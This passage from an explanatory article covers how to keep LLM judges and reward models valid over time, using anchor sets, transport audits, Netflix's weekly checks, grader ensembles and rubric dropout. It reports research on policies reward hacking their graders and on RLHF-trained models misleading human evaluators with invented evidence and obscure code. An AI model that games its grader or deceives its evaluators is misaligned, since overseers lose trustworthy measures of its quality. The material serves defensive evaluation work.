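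In half of those 120 runs, the system had also got worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in these runs, because nobody can trust an alarm about the system while the judge is unreliable. A developer who gets this verdict therefore still has to check the system after fixing the judge.

The method also depends on rescoring anchors often enough. When Li used 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 outputs, the rule attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

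The usual rolling test compares the recent average gap with the normal one and has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time. That risk is reasonable for a single test, but the monitor repeats the test after every anchor score, about 240 times per stream. Li also tried an older method, Page–Hinkley, after tuning it to avoid false alarms. It rarely raised any, but it detected the new judge version in only 8 percent of the runs on chatbot answers.

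Developers who know when the grader's version changes can use a simpler check by having both versions score the same outputs. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest shift required about 100. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 anchor scores can show whether a new version has changed the origin, order or resolution.

The anchors should resemble the outputs the grader will score. Zhang and Yang deliberately included very clean and very flawed proposals among their anchors. The new Gemma judge seemed 0.30 standard deviations stricter on those anchors, compared with 0.11 on ordinary proposals.

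### Why an anchor set cannot reveal exploitation

The outputs in an anchor set never change, so only a change in the grader can change their scores. Li's rule uses this fact to distinguish a changed judge from a worse system, but it also means that anchors can't reveal exploitation. Suppose a policy trained against e-rater learned to repeat its paragraphs. E-rater would give the anchor essays the same scores as before, because none of them would contain this repetition.

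Li's test on the system's scores would not help either. It assumes the grader's scores are correct and detects only a fall, while exploitation makes the scores rise. The test would not flag a problem, and the developer would probably conclude that the system had improved. To find the problem, someone would have to rate the system's new outputs independently of the grader.

### Different outputs, same grader

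Rescoring the anchors also misses output shift, since an unchanged grader will keep giving them their usual scores while it misjudges new kinds of output. Outputs can shift even without optimization. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges trained on answers from current models have difficulty with answers from later models but less difficulty with answers from older ones. Dietz and colleagues raise a similar concern about search engines, where researchers validate a grader on systems that were good when the test collection was built and then rely on it to recognise the best future systems, which may work very differently.

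Kleinkop and colleagues studied output shift with 600 German and English conversations from online shopping. People had rated the chatbot's behaviour for bias, toxicity and personalization on a scale from 1 to 5, and the judge had to predict the average of the three ratings. The researchers built streams of 500 conversation turns and abruptly changed the mix of human scores after turn 214. At six points in each stream, a program revised the judge's prompt using the human ratings collected so far. The fifth revision, at turn 265, was the first after the shift.

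The table shows the judges' average error in points for four of the twelve combinations of judge and revision method, on streams in which low human scores came first.

| Judge and method of revision | Before the shift | Just after the shift | After the next revision | After the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubric | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, new instructions, then examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
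| Gemma 4, new rubric | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, added rules and examples | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

All four judges became less accurate after the shift, and none fully recovered. But another judge, GPT-5.4-nano with the original prompt, became more accurate. The improvements that Kleinkop and colleagues report over that prompt imply that its error fell from about 0.8 before the shift to about 0.6 just after it. For a while, it was more accurate than the judge with the new rubric.

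Revising a judge to match people on recent outputs can make it more dependent on those outputs. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the rubrics had become too specialized, but they did not test this directly. A developer who tunes a judge's prompt until it does well in an agreement study takes the same risk.

In one version, the program revised GPT-5.4-nano's rubric sooner, whenever the average error over the last 20 turns reached 0.4, instead of on a fixed schedule. This lowered the error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47.

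The experiment tested recalibration under favorable conditions, because the program received a human rating of every turn immediately. A company with such ratings would not need a judge. Real feedback is rarer, slower and less consistent, so recovery would probably take longer. Each type of stream also had only three samples, so small differences between the methods are unreliable.

### Raters who revise their criteria

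Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that the human standard, treated as fixed so far, can change even during an agreement study. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and picks the automatic checks that best match those marks. Nine professionals who work with language models tried it on a task adapted from a real product.

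Shankar and colleagues observed what they call criteria drift. Their participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out the criteria by grading. They kept refining them as they saw more outputs, and some went back to change earlier grades. Some of the criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

The study had nine participants and didn't measure how many grades changed, so it can't show how much criteria drift affects an agreement coefficient. But it does identify one way a careful agreement study can become outdated. If a new version of a chatbot starts flattering its users, raters may add a criterion that never occurred to them when they rated the old version. The grader will then still match their old ratings but not the standard they now apply.

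Frozen ratings can't reveal this change, because both the ratings and the grader's scores on the anchors will stay the same. If the developer then adds the new criterion to the grader's prompt, a check against the anchors may indicate a problem even though the grader has improved. Li therefore recommends having people rate the anchors again periodically.

### Ratings that may not express a preference

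Revising a criterion implies that the rater has an opinion, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings express no stable opinion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually means training a policy against a reward model.

People sometimes give different ratings when they rate the same or very similar content more than once. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of 683 such pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 points to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

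This differs from items with several defensible ratings, because it is hard to think of a good reason to rate a greeting 10 one day and 100 another. If such variation were purely random, it would lower a study's agreement coefficient but mostly average out over many raters.

Some of the variation in human ratings is not random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. A developer who repeats a study with a more careful panel could therefore get a different human standard even if the grader, the outputs and public opinion had not changed.

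Ghafouri and colleagues accept that ratings are probably stable when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody knows how common the problem is elsewhere. Their figures for PluriHarms are somewhat uncertain because an automatic similarity measure picked the pairs, and some of the requests did differ in how harmful they were. The evidence is a good reason to have raters repeat a few items, especially for qualities such as harmfulness, but it doesn't discredit human ratings in general.

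The grader can also influence the human standard directly. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a language model's answer before giving their own tended to adopt it, even when it was wrong. If raters check a grader's labels instead of rating the outputs from scratch, agreement can rise even if the grader has not improved. Dietz and colleagues suggest inserting deliberately wrong labels to see whether the raters notice.

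### Raters misled by a trained model

Training can also change outputs in ways that make people worse at rating them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on questions about long stories and on programming problems, where they could check human verdicts against known correct answers.

The researchers trained two models on the story questions. One was trained with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such answers, and the other with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. Evaluators then had three minutes to check an answer about a story or ten minutes to check a program.

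| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were correct hardly more often. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so they had not become careless. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

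A later check casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, examined the original code. The training code cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the questions were impossible to answer, and the reward models never saw the stories at all. As a result, the policy could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could reward answers only for sounding correct.

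The three researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full stories and used a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In the original setup, it had stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it.

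They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained a model in only one of the three settings. In programming, the original code had also cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the original measurements of the evaluators still stand. They show that people can become worse at checking a model's outputs after the model is rewarded for outputs that seem right, at least if the grader can't check whether they are right. According to the blog post, the original authors regard the reward models' limited information as deliberate. It is not unusual for a grader to see an answer without its source.

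### How agreement survives when the raters are wrong

In the programming task, the two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' ratings, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators, which would usually count as a good result for a grader. But a program's actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the ratings. This was lower than the reward's correlation because the reward's errors partly overlapped with the evaluators' errors.

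During training, a policy can learn to exploit a mistake shared by the grader and the raters without reducing their agreement. Suppose the grader and the raters both approve any program that passes a few simple tests, and the policy learns to write more programs that pass those tests but fail on harder cases. In this invented example, each column covers 100 programs.

| Program | Before training | After training |
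|---|---|---|
| Correct, and both approve it | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong, but both approve it | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong, and both reject it | 45 | 15 |

The grader and the raters agree on every program, so kappa is 1.00 both before and after training, but the share of approved programs that are correct falls from 73 to 47 percent. Repeating the agreement study with the same raters would show perfect agreement and would not reveal this drop.

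In the e-rater experiment, agreement fell because readers could see that an essay repeated itself. A new agreement study with ordinary raters can find errors that only the grader makes, but not errors that the raters make too. To find those, the developer needs a standard that is less likely to be wrong about the optimized outputs. Wen and colleagues could detect these errors because their programming problems had many more tests, 34 on average, and because the correct answers to the story questions came from people who had read without a time limit.

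## Testing again whether the grader is valid

People have to rate some of a changed system's outputs to find out whether the grader still works on them. A developer could repeat the original agreement study on these outputs, but kappa or correlation might fall only because the new outputs are more alike. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a more direct test, which checks whether a given score still predicts the same human rating.

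### The transport audit

The test is an audit of transport, meaning whether the relation between score and true quality on one set of outputs also holds on another. It works as follows:

1. People rate a sample of the old system's outputs, and the grader scores the same outputs.
2. The developer uses these pairs to fit a map from score to expected human rating. Landesberg and Narayan use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting map that never falls as the score rises.
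3. The new system answers a random sample of prompts, and people rate the answers. This is the audit sample.
4. For each answer, the developer subtracts the rating that the map predicts from the rating that people gave. The difference is the residual.
5. If the mean residual is too far from zero to be chance, the old map doesn't work for the new system.

Suppose that the old system's answers with a score of 8 had an average human rating of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the new system's answers with a score of 8 average only 0.55, their mean residual is −0.15, and the grader overrates them. The mean residual over all scores also shows how wrong the new system's estimated quality is, because:

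average human rating = average predicted rating + mean residual

This holds whatever the grader's faults are. It also holds when the prompts are the same as in the original study, because a newly trained system can give different kinds of answers to them.

### The benchmark of five systems

Landesberg and Narayan tried the audit on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They used the same kinds of systems as in Landesberg's best-of-n experiment: four serious Llama systems and one set up to give confusing, low-quality answers. They fitted the map on answers from one of the Llama systems and audited the other four systems. The grader was GPT-4.1-nano, and GPT-5 stood in for the human raters, so the experiment tests whether a cheap grader's scores still predict an expensive grader's.

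The other three Llama systems passed. The unhelpful system had a mean residual of −0.31, so the map overrated its answers by almost a third of the scale on average. The system still ranked last. Landesberg and Narayan therefore kept the ranking but refused to report an absolute score for that system.

The unhelpful system is an easy case for the audit. The researchers built it to be bad and did not train it against the grader, so its answers did not come from a search for the grader's errors. They found a subtler failure on Python exercises, where automatic tests showed which programs were correct. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). This result still doesn't show how well the audit detects exploitation after training.

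The earlier invented example, in which the grader slightly overrates a rare bad answer called C, suggests how the audit would work on selected outputs. C scores slightly higher than the good answer A, so an isotonic map can't predict a lower rating for C than for A, and it assigns both their joint average, 0.88. If the grader picks the best of 100 answers, the predicted average is 0.88 and the true average is 0.47, so the mean residual is −0.41. With the best of four, the mean residual is only −0.02, which a small audit would probably miss.

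The benchmark also shows how misleading raw scores can be. Landesberg and Narayan calculated 95 percent confidence intervals directly from the grader's scores, using 50 random seeds. None of the intervals contained the true average (0 percent coverage). Such intervals account for random variation in the choice of prompts, but not for a grader that scores too high or too low.

Ordinary intervals around the mapped scores had coverage of only 15 to 52 percent because they treated the map as exact. Coverage reached about 95 percent when the researchers corrected for the average residual and refitted the map on many resamples of the data. These figures exclude the unhelpful system, so they apply only to systems for which the map still worked.

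Raw scores were much better for ranking the systems, putting 90.9 percent of pairs in the right order. A map that also accounted for answer length raised this to 94.4 percent. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better may therefore lose little by using raw scores, as long as neither system has gained from the grader's errors.

### How many outputs to rate

The size of the audit sample depends on the smallest shift that the developer wants to detect:

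ratings needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation of residuals / shift)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of that size. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula gives:

| Shift in mean residual | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,225 |
| 0.05 | 196 |
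| 0.10 | 49 |
| 0.31 | 6 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many ratings are needed when the sample is very small, so a developer probably needs to rate about ten outputs to detect a shift of 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 ratings per system, which is enough to detect shifts of about 0.05 to 0.10 under the same assumption.

Exploitation can be harder to detect than that. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the medical policy trained with the weak grader lost 0.016 points on HealthBench between steps 200 and 450. An audit would need about 1,900 ratings to detect a shift of that size. The weak grader's score rose over the same steps, so the shift in the residuals was probably larger, but a sample of 50 could still have missed it.

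A small audit can also pass a bad grader. With 20 ratings, the test has only about a 15 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05. It is safer to decide in advance how large a shift is tolerable, and to keep the grader only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the mean residual lies entirely within that limit. If the limit is 0.05, a grader that has not shifted needs about 215 ratings to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

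The limit should be small compared with the improvement the developer wants to confirm. If the predicted ratings have risen by 0.05 since the last version, a shift of −0.05 would mean the system hasn't improved.

Frequent audits also raise false alarms. A weekly test at the 5 percent significance level would raise about two or three a year even if the grader stayed valid. Landesberg and Narayan audited four systems, so they lowered the threshold for each test to 1.25 percent.

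### Errors that a zero average can hide

The mean residual can be zero even when the grader is wrong about some kinds of output. Suppose people rate nine tenths of the new system's answers 0.05 higher than the map predicts, and the remaining tenth 0.45 lower. The mean residual is then zero, but the grader badly overrates one answer in ten.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest sorting the audit sample by score, dividing it into ten groups and checking the residuals in each. If the overrated answers all had top scores, this check would reveal them. But 200 ratings leave only 20 per group, so the smallest detectable shift is about 0.16, or 0.20 after correcting for ten tests. Since optimization tends to concentrate errors among high scores, a developer can have people rate extra outputs from the top groups and give each of those outputs less weight in the overall mean.

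Optimized outputs may also score higher than anything in the original study. An isotonic map is flat beyond the highest score it was fitted on, so it gives all such outputs the same estimated quality, without data to support that estimate. Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign if more than 5 percent of the new scores lie outside the original range.

The audit also doesn't test whether the grader can identify the better of several answers to the same prompt. If the grader will be used for best-of-n selection or training, people should rate several answers to each prompt so that the developer can measure recovery as well as the mean residual.

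Raters may have changed their standard since the first study. A simple check is to mix some of the old system's outputs into the audit sample without telling the raters which are which. If the raters now score those old outputs lower too, at least part of the shift comes from the raters. This check won't reveal errors that the raters and the grader share.

### Combining grader scores with human ratings

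The ratings in an audit sample can also correct the estimate of the new system's quality. The method belongs to a family that statisticians call prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average predicted rating of all outputs + mean residual of the rated outputs

Suppose the map predicts an average rating of 0.80 for 5,000 outputs. People rate 200 of them, chosen at random, and the mean residual is −0.06, so the estimate is 0.74. With the same standard deviation of 0.25, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.78.

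The grader's scores make this interval narrower than one based on the 200 ratings alone. If r is the correlation between predicted and human ratings on the new system and the grader scores far more outputs than people rate, then:

equivalent number of ratings = actual number / (1 − r²)

200 human ratings are worth about 556 when r = 0.8 but only about 257 when r = 0.47, so a weak grader saves little human work.

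The rated outputs must come from the system under assessment. The developer fitted the map to the old system's outputs, so the mean residual on those outputs is close to zero. Reusing the old ratings would therefore add a correction of about zero, regardless of how the new system behaved. In the benchmark, this would have left the unhelpful system's estimate 0.31 too high, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

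With fresh ratings, the estimate stays unbiased even if the system has exploited the grader, but the residuals usually become more variable, which widens the interval. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the map after a failed audit because the correction repairs only the overall average. The correction also doesn't change how the grader ranks answers, so it can't make an exploited grader safe to use for selection or training.

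An older method corrects pass-or-fail verdicts using the grader's error rates:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − f) / (h − f)

Here h is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and f is the share of bad outputs that it passes. Landesberg and Narayan compared this older method with their map on 9,999 pairs of answers. The map's typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the older method, and its intervals were about nine times narrower.

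But the map was more sensitive to the mix of outputs. The first answer was better in about half of the pairs. When the researchers fitted the map on a sample where the first answer was better in only 30 percent of pairs, its estimates were 0.14 too low, while the older method's stayed within 0.007 of the truth. A developer who balanced the original sample between good and bad outputs should therefore reweight it to the natural mix before fitting a map. Both methods still need fresh ratings after optimization, because optimization can change f as easily as it can change the map.

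### Netflix's weekly checks

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix kept testing its LLM judges during a five-week experiment with tens of millions of members. Netflix tried out short explanations of its recommendations on its mobile app, such as a line comparing a holiday romance with one the viewer had already watched. A language model wrote the explanations, and the judges checked hundreds of thousands of them a week against three required criteria.

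The company started with about 900 explanations labelled by people. It deliberately included many failures (about 54 percent) and borderline cases, so agreement on this set doesn't show how often the judges are wrong about ordinary explanations. People then labelled about 300 new explanations every week. The weekly sample had fixed shares of explanations that had passed immediately, passed after revision or never passed, and it favoured newly added titles, where the company thought drift was most likely. At least three people labelled each explanation, and the majority label became the standard. Over five weeks, the weekly samples come to about 1,500 explanations and at least 4,500 labels.

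Netflix did not use a fixed threshold. It compared the judges with the human raters:

judge's result ≥ raters' average result − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' results

Each result measures agreement with the majority label, such as the share of bad explanations that the judge or rater caught. If three raters caught 85, 80 and 75 percent, the judge would have to catch at least 70 percent, but only 60 percent if they caught 90, 80 and 70 percent.

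This band stops the company from blaming a judge for a week of difficult explanations, because raters also disagree more about those. But if optimization makes outputs harder for people to assess, the raters would disagree more, the requirement would fall, and a worse judge could pass. A standard deviation from as few as three raters is also very rough.

The judges stayed within the band every week, including on new titles, so Netflix never had to retune them. This is reasonable evidence that they stayed valid for five weeks by the company's standard, but not that the retuning process works in live use. Kong and colleagues also caution that their experiments can't show how the programme would handle changes over several years.

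Weekly reviews found problems that the agreement figures did not show. Some explanations compared two stand-up specials with similar tags but very different cultural contexts, and others met every required criterion but were confusing. When a problem recurs, experts revise the guidelines that the raters and judges follow.

Netflix's system also optimizes mildly against its own judges. When a judge rejects a draft, the writing model receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. Suppose the model can write only bad explanations for a certain title, and the judge wrongly passes 10 percent of them. If the errors are independent, at least one of four drafts will pass 34 percent of the time. The weekly sample includes revised explanations, so the company could check whether the judges are less accurate on those. Kong and colleagues report separate checks only for new titles.

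The experiment also measured members' viewing behavior, which did not depend on the judges. Members who saw explanations watched 0.2 percent more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and 0.3 percent more of their sessions ended with them finding something to watch. The explanations therefore seem to have been useful. But no group saw explanations that the judges had not checked, so the result doesn't show how much the judges contributed.

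### When to test again

A weekly schedule suits Netflix because its catalogue changes gradually and new titles keep arriving. Regular checks can also catch unannounced changes, such as a provider's update to a model. Dietz and colleagues propose a slower schedule for search research, in which researchers would jointly build test collections from recent systems and graders each year. They could then check whether the graders still identify the best systems.

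A calendar works less well for training, because a policy can go through an entire training run between two monthly audits. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It makes more sense to link audits to events that could change the relation between score and quality:

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| New grader version | Scores from both versions on the anchor set |
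| New model or prompt in the graded system | A random sample of the new system's outputs |
| More answers to choose from, or further training | Outputs after this optimization, with extra ratings of high-scoring ones |
| New users, languages or topics | Outputs for the new group |
| No known change for several weeks or months | A random sample of current outputs |

The third event requires a measure of how much optimization has taken place. Gao and colleagues found that quality depended on the square root of the KL divergence from the original system, so a developer could run an audit each time that square root grew by a set amount. For best-of-n, the audits would fall at roughly n = 4, 16 and 64. This spacing is a rule of thumb inferred from their curves, and a grader with an unusual flaw could fail between two audits.

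Companies that test changes on real users can get some of this evidence without extra ratings. Dietz and colleagues describe how the design company Canva first tests changes to its search engine on documents and queries generated by an LLM, then tries the promising ones on users. As long as both tests favour the same changes, Canva sees no need for human raters in the first stage. But this comparison covers only the changes that reach users, so it can't show how many good ones the first stage rejected.

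### Acting on a failed audit

If the mean residual has shifted but the grader still ranks answers to the same prompt well, the developer can refit the map with the new ratings and keep using the grader for selection. If recovery has fallen close to zero, or people rate the highest-scoring outputs far below what the map predicts, the developer should stop selecting or training with the grader. In training, it's also sensible to go back to the last checkpoint that passed, because fixing the grader won't undo the behavior the policy has already learned.

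When a judge fails, Netflix plans to retune the judge's rubric on the enlarged set of labels. A person has to approve the new rubric, and the company keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back. A retuned judge is a new grader, so it needs its own test, and a fair test requires labels that weren't used for retuning. Netflix adds each week's labels to its tuning data, so the next week's sample would be the first suitable test.

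### Official guidance

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* tells developers to realign a judge whenever they update its underlying model or fundamentally change their application's features. It doesn't list selection or training against the judge as a reason to test again.

The recommended samples are small. Experts label 30 to 50 outputs and refine their rubric until the kappa between experts is at least 0.61. The developer then tests the judge on another 15 to 20 labelled outputs. If the judge agrees with the experts on 18 of 20 outputs in a balanced sample, kappa is 0.80, but the 95 percent confidence interval extends down to about 0.54. Google also suggests having an LLM write the first labels for experts to correct, which saves time, but the experts may accept those labels without correcting them.

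*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes a three-part method for auditing LLM judges that Google outlined in October 2026. The method has developers check whether a judge gives the same output the same score each time, compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, and use several judges. Google suggests that disagreement between at least two different models can reveal a decline in evaluation quality without immediate human review.

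Disagreement between judges is a good reason to run an audit. But LLM judges can share biases, as Pombal and colleagues' translation experiment suggested, so their agreement is a poor reason to skip the audit.

*Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, uses Bayesian regression models to assess an automated grader while answering the research question that the grader's scores are meant to address. A researcher could add a term to such a model for how much more the grader favours one system than people do. With ratings of outputs from both systems, that term would measure much the same thing as the difference between the systems' mean residuals.

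### What repeated testing costs

Landesberg and Narayan put the cost of scoring all five systems' answers with GPT-5 at $55. Scoring every answer with the cheap grader, and 5 percent of one system's answers with GPT-5 as well, cost $4.05 and still ranked 99 percent of pairs of systems correctly. They estimate that audits would add 10 to 20 percent to the cost at first.

If people supply the ratings, auditing new systems can cost more than the original study. Fitting the map took about 250 GPT-5 scores, while auditing four new systems at the recommended 50 to 200 ratings each would take 200 to 800 more.

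*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, gives an idea of the human work involved. It studied LLM judges that checked feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. People spent about 200 hours labelling feedback from five language models, or about 40 hours per model. Rejecting feedback whenever at least 4 of 14 judges objected reduced the judges' largest error to 2.8 percent. A correction based on the human labels reduced it to 1.2 percent. Whether the extra accuracy is worth 200 hours of labelling depends on how a developer plans to use the results.

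Synthetic tests are easier to repeat because they don't need new human ratings. Rohlfs and colleagues can rerun MagicSchool's set of deliberately blatant failures whenever they change a judge. But a fixed set contains only the failures its creators thought of, so it can't replace a sample of the current system's outputs.

At five minutes per rating, an audit of 196 outputs takes about 16 hours, or 49 hours with three raters per output. That is manageable before a major release but a lot of work to repeat at every checkpoint in a training run. A developer could check most checkpoints with a stronger reference grader and have people rate outputs from only a few, including the one intended for release. The reference grader also needs an audit, since a policy trained against one language model grader may learn habits that another model also overrates.

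## Design choices that keep a grader valid for longer

Between audits, developers can use a second grader to notice exploitation sooner, or make exploitation harder by changing the reward, the rubric or the training method.

### A second grader kept out of the optimization

A developer can train a model on one grader's scores and periodically have a second grader score the same outputs. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the second grader's fall, the model has probably begun to exploit the training grader.

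In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini applying the rubrics. To measure exploitation, they had both GPT-4o-mini and a reference grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the policy's answers to questions from other collections every 20 steps. Claude costs about 20 times as much, so they could afford it for these checks but not for training.

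In medicine, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72 percent. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The size of the gap between the two scores is hard to interpret, because a lenient grader gives higher scores than a strict one. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score rise while the other falls. Claude might have been unusually harsh on the policy's new style, and no people rated the answers. However, the late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, so their quality probably did decline.

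A second grader can't detect errors it shares with the first. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the graders' scores alone can never reveal a shared error. If three graders all give an answer 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so a developer needs outside evidence to distinguish them, such as a human rating or a known correct answer.

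The choice of second grader can also change the conclusion. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out graders from different model families. The graders' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that scored higher with one grader tended to score lower with the other.

A second grader also becomes less independent once a developer uses it to pick a checkpoint, so the final assessment should come from people or a third grader.

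### Averaging several graders

A developer can also average the extra graders' scores and train on the result, instead of holding those graders back. If only one of five graders makes an error, averaging cuts the error's effect to a fifth. In 2024, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles (groups of reward models) reduce overoptimization. Ramé and colleagues averaged the models' internal weights instead, which leaves only one reward model to run. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to save computation, such as giving several reward models a shared network.

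The benefit depends on how closely the graders' errors are correlated. If the errors are equally large:

effective number of graders = J / (1 + (J − 1) × c)

Afrin and Shihab found that four graders were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies that the graders' errors had an average correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even a thousand graders would be worth fewer than two independent ones. The four graders may be worth somewhat more than 1.5, because the researchers measured errors against another model's scores, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all four graders share.

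*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a similar result for training. If the graders are right on average, adding more of them brings the policy's quality closer to the best achievable, and with J graders the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. If the graders share a bias, adding more instead brings the policy closer to what that bias favours.

Ensembles still help somewhat with selection. In another test, Afrin and Shihab used up to five graders to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. The answers came from a very small model that was rarely right. Averaging the scores of all five graders selected a correct answer for 10 percent of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than using the graders individually. But about 37 percent of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the ensemble failed on most of the problems where it could have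 selected one. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than a plain average, within the margin of error.

Training can also exploit an ensemble of graders. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was four language models' average confidence that a solution was good, and one of the four was the policy itself. Accuracy on maths problems improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

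### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric dropout needs no extra graders. Yang, Guo and colleagues changed only how they calculated the reward:

1. At each training step, a program randomly picks some of a prompt's criteria to ignore, usually 30 to 50 percent, but always keeps at least three.
2. The judge marks all the criteria, and the reward counts only the ones that remain.
3. All 16 answers to the prompt get the same selection, so their scores stay comparable.
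4. The program makes a new selection at the next step.

Suppose a policy learns that a bulleted summary always satisfies the criterion "well-organized". With dropout, that trick adds no reward on steps where the criterion is left out, while an answer that is better in many ways keeps most of its advantage. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

The table shows Claude's average scores between steps 400 and 600, in percent. The last column shows the highest score any checkpoint reached without dropout.

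| Policy and subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Best checkpoint, no dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout raised the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. It also narrowed the gap between the two judges for the 8B policy, from 37.2 to 29.5 points in science and from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine.

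But dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the 8B policy's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50 percent dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Stopping training at the right time would have worked better, since the best checkpoint without dropout beat the late dropout average in every row. Choosing the best of about 30 checkpoints inflates its score a little through luck, but probably not by enough to explain the gap of 10 points or more in science. The best checkpoints with dropout scored about the same as those without, so dropout mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop.

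Most of these figures come from single training runs. The researchers repeated the 4B medical run with 50 percent dropout, and the second run averaged 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective. If three criteria ask for the same thing, 50 percent dropout removes all three only about one time in eight. Block dropout groups similar criteria and hides each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two 4B medical runs.

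Neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Missing criteria are the target of RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Rubric Armor*. Before training starts, language models repeatedly attack and repair each rubric:

1. An attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion while failing the task.
2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks. A separate judge, who doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is real and serious.
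3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The grader checks that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

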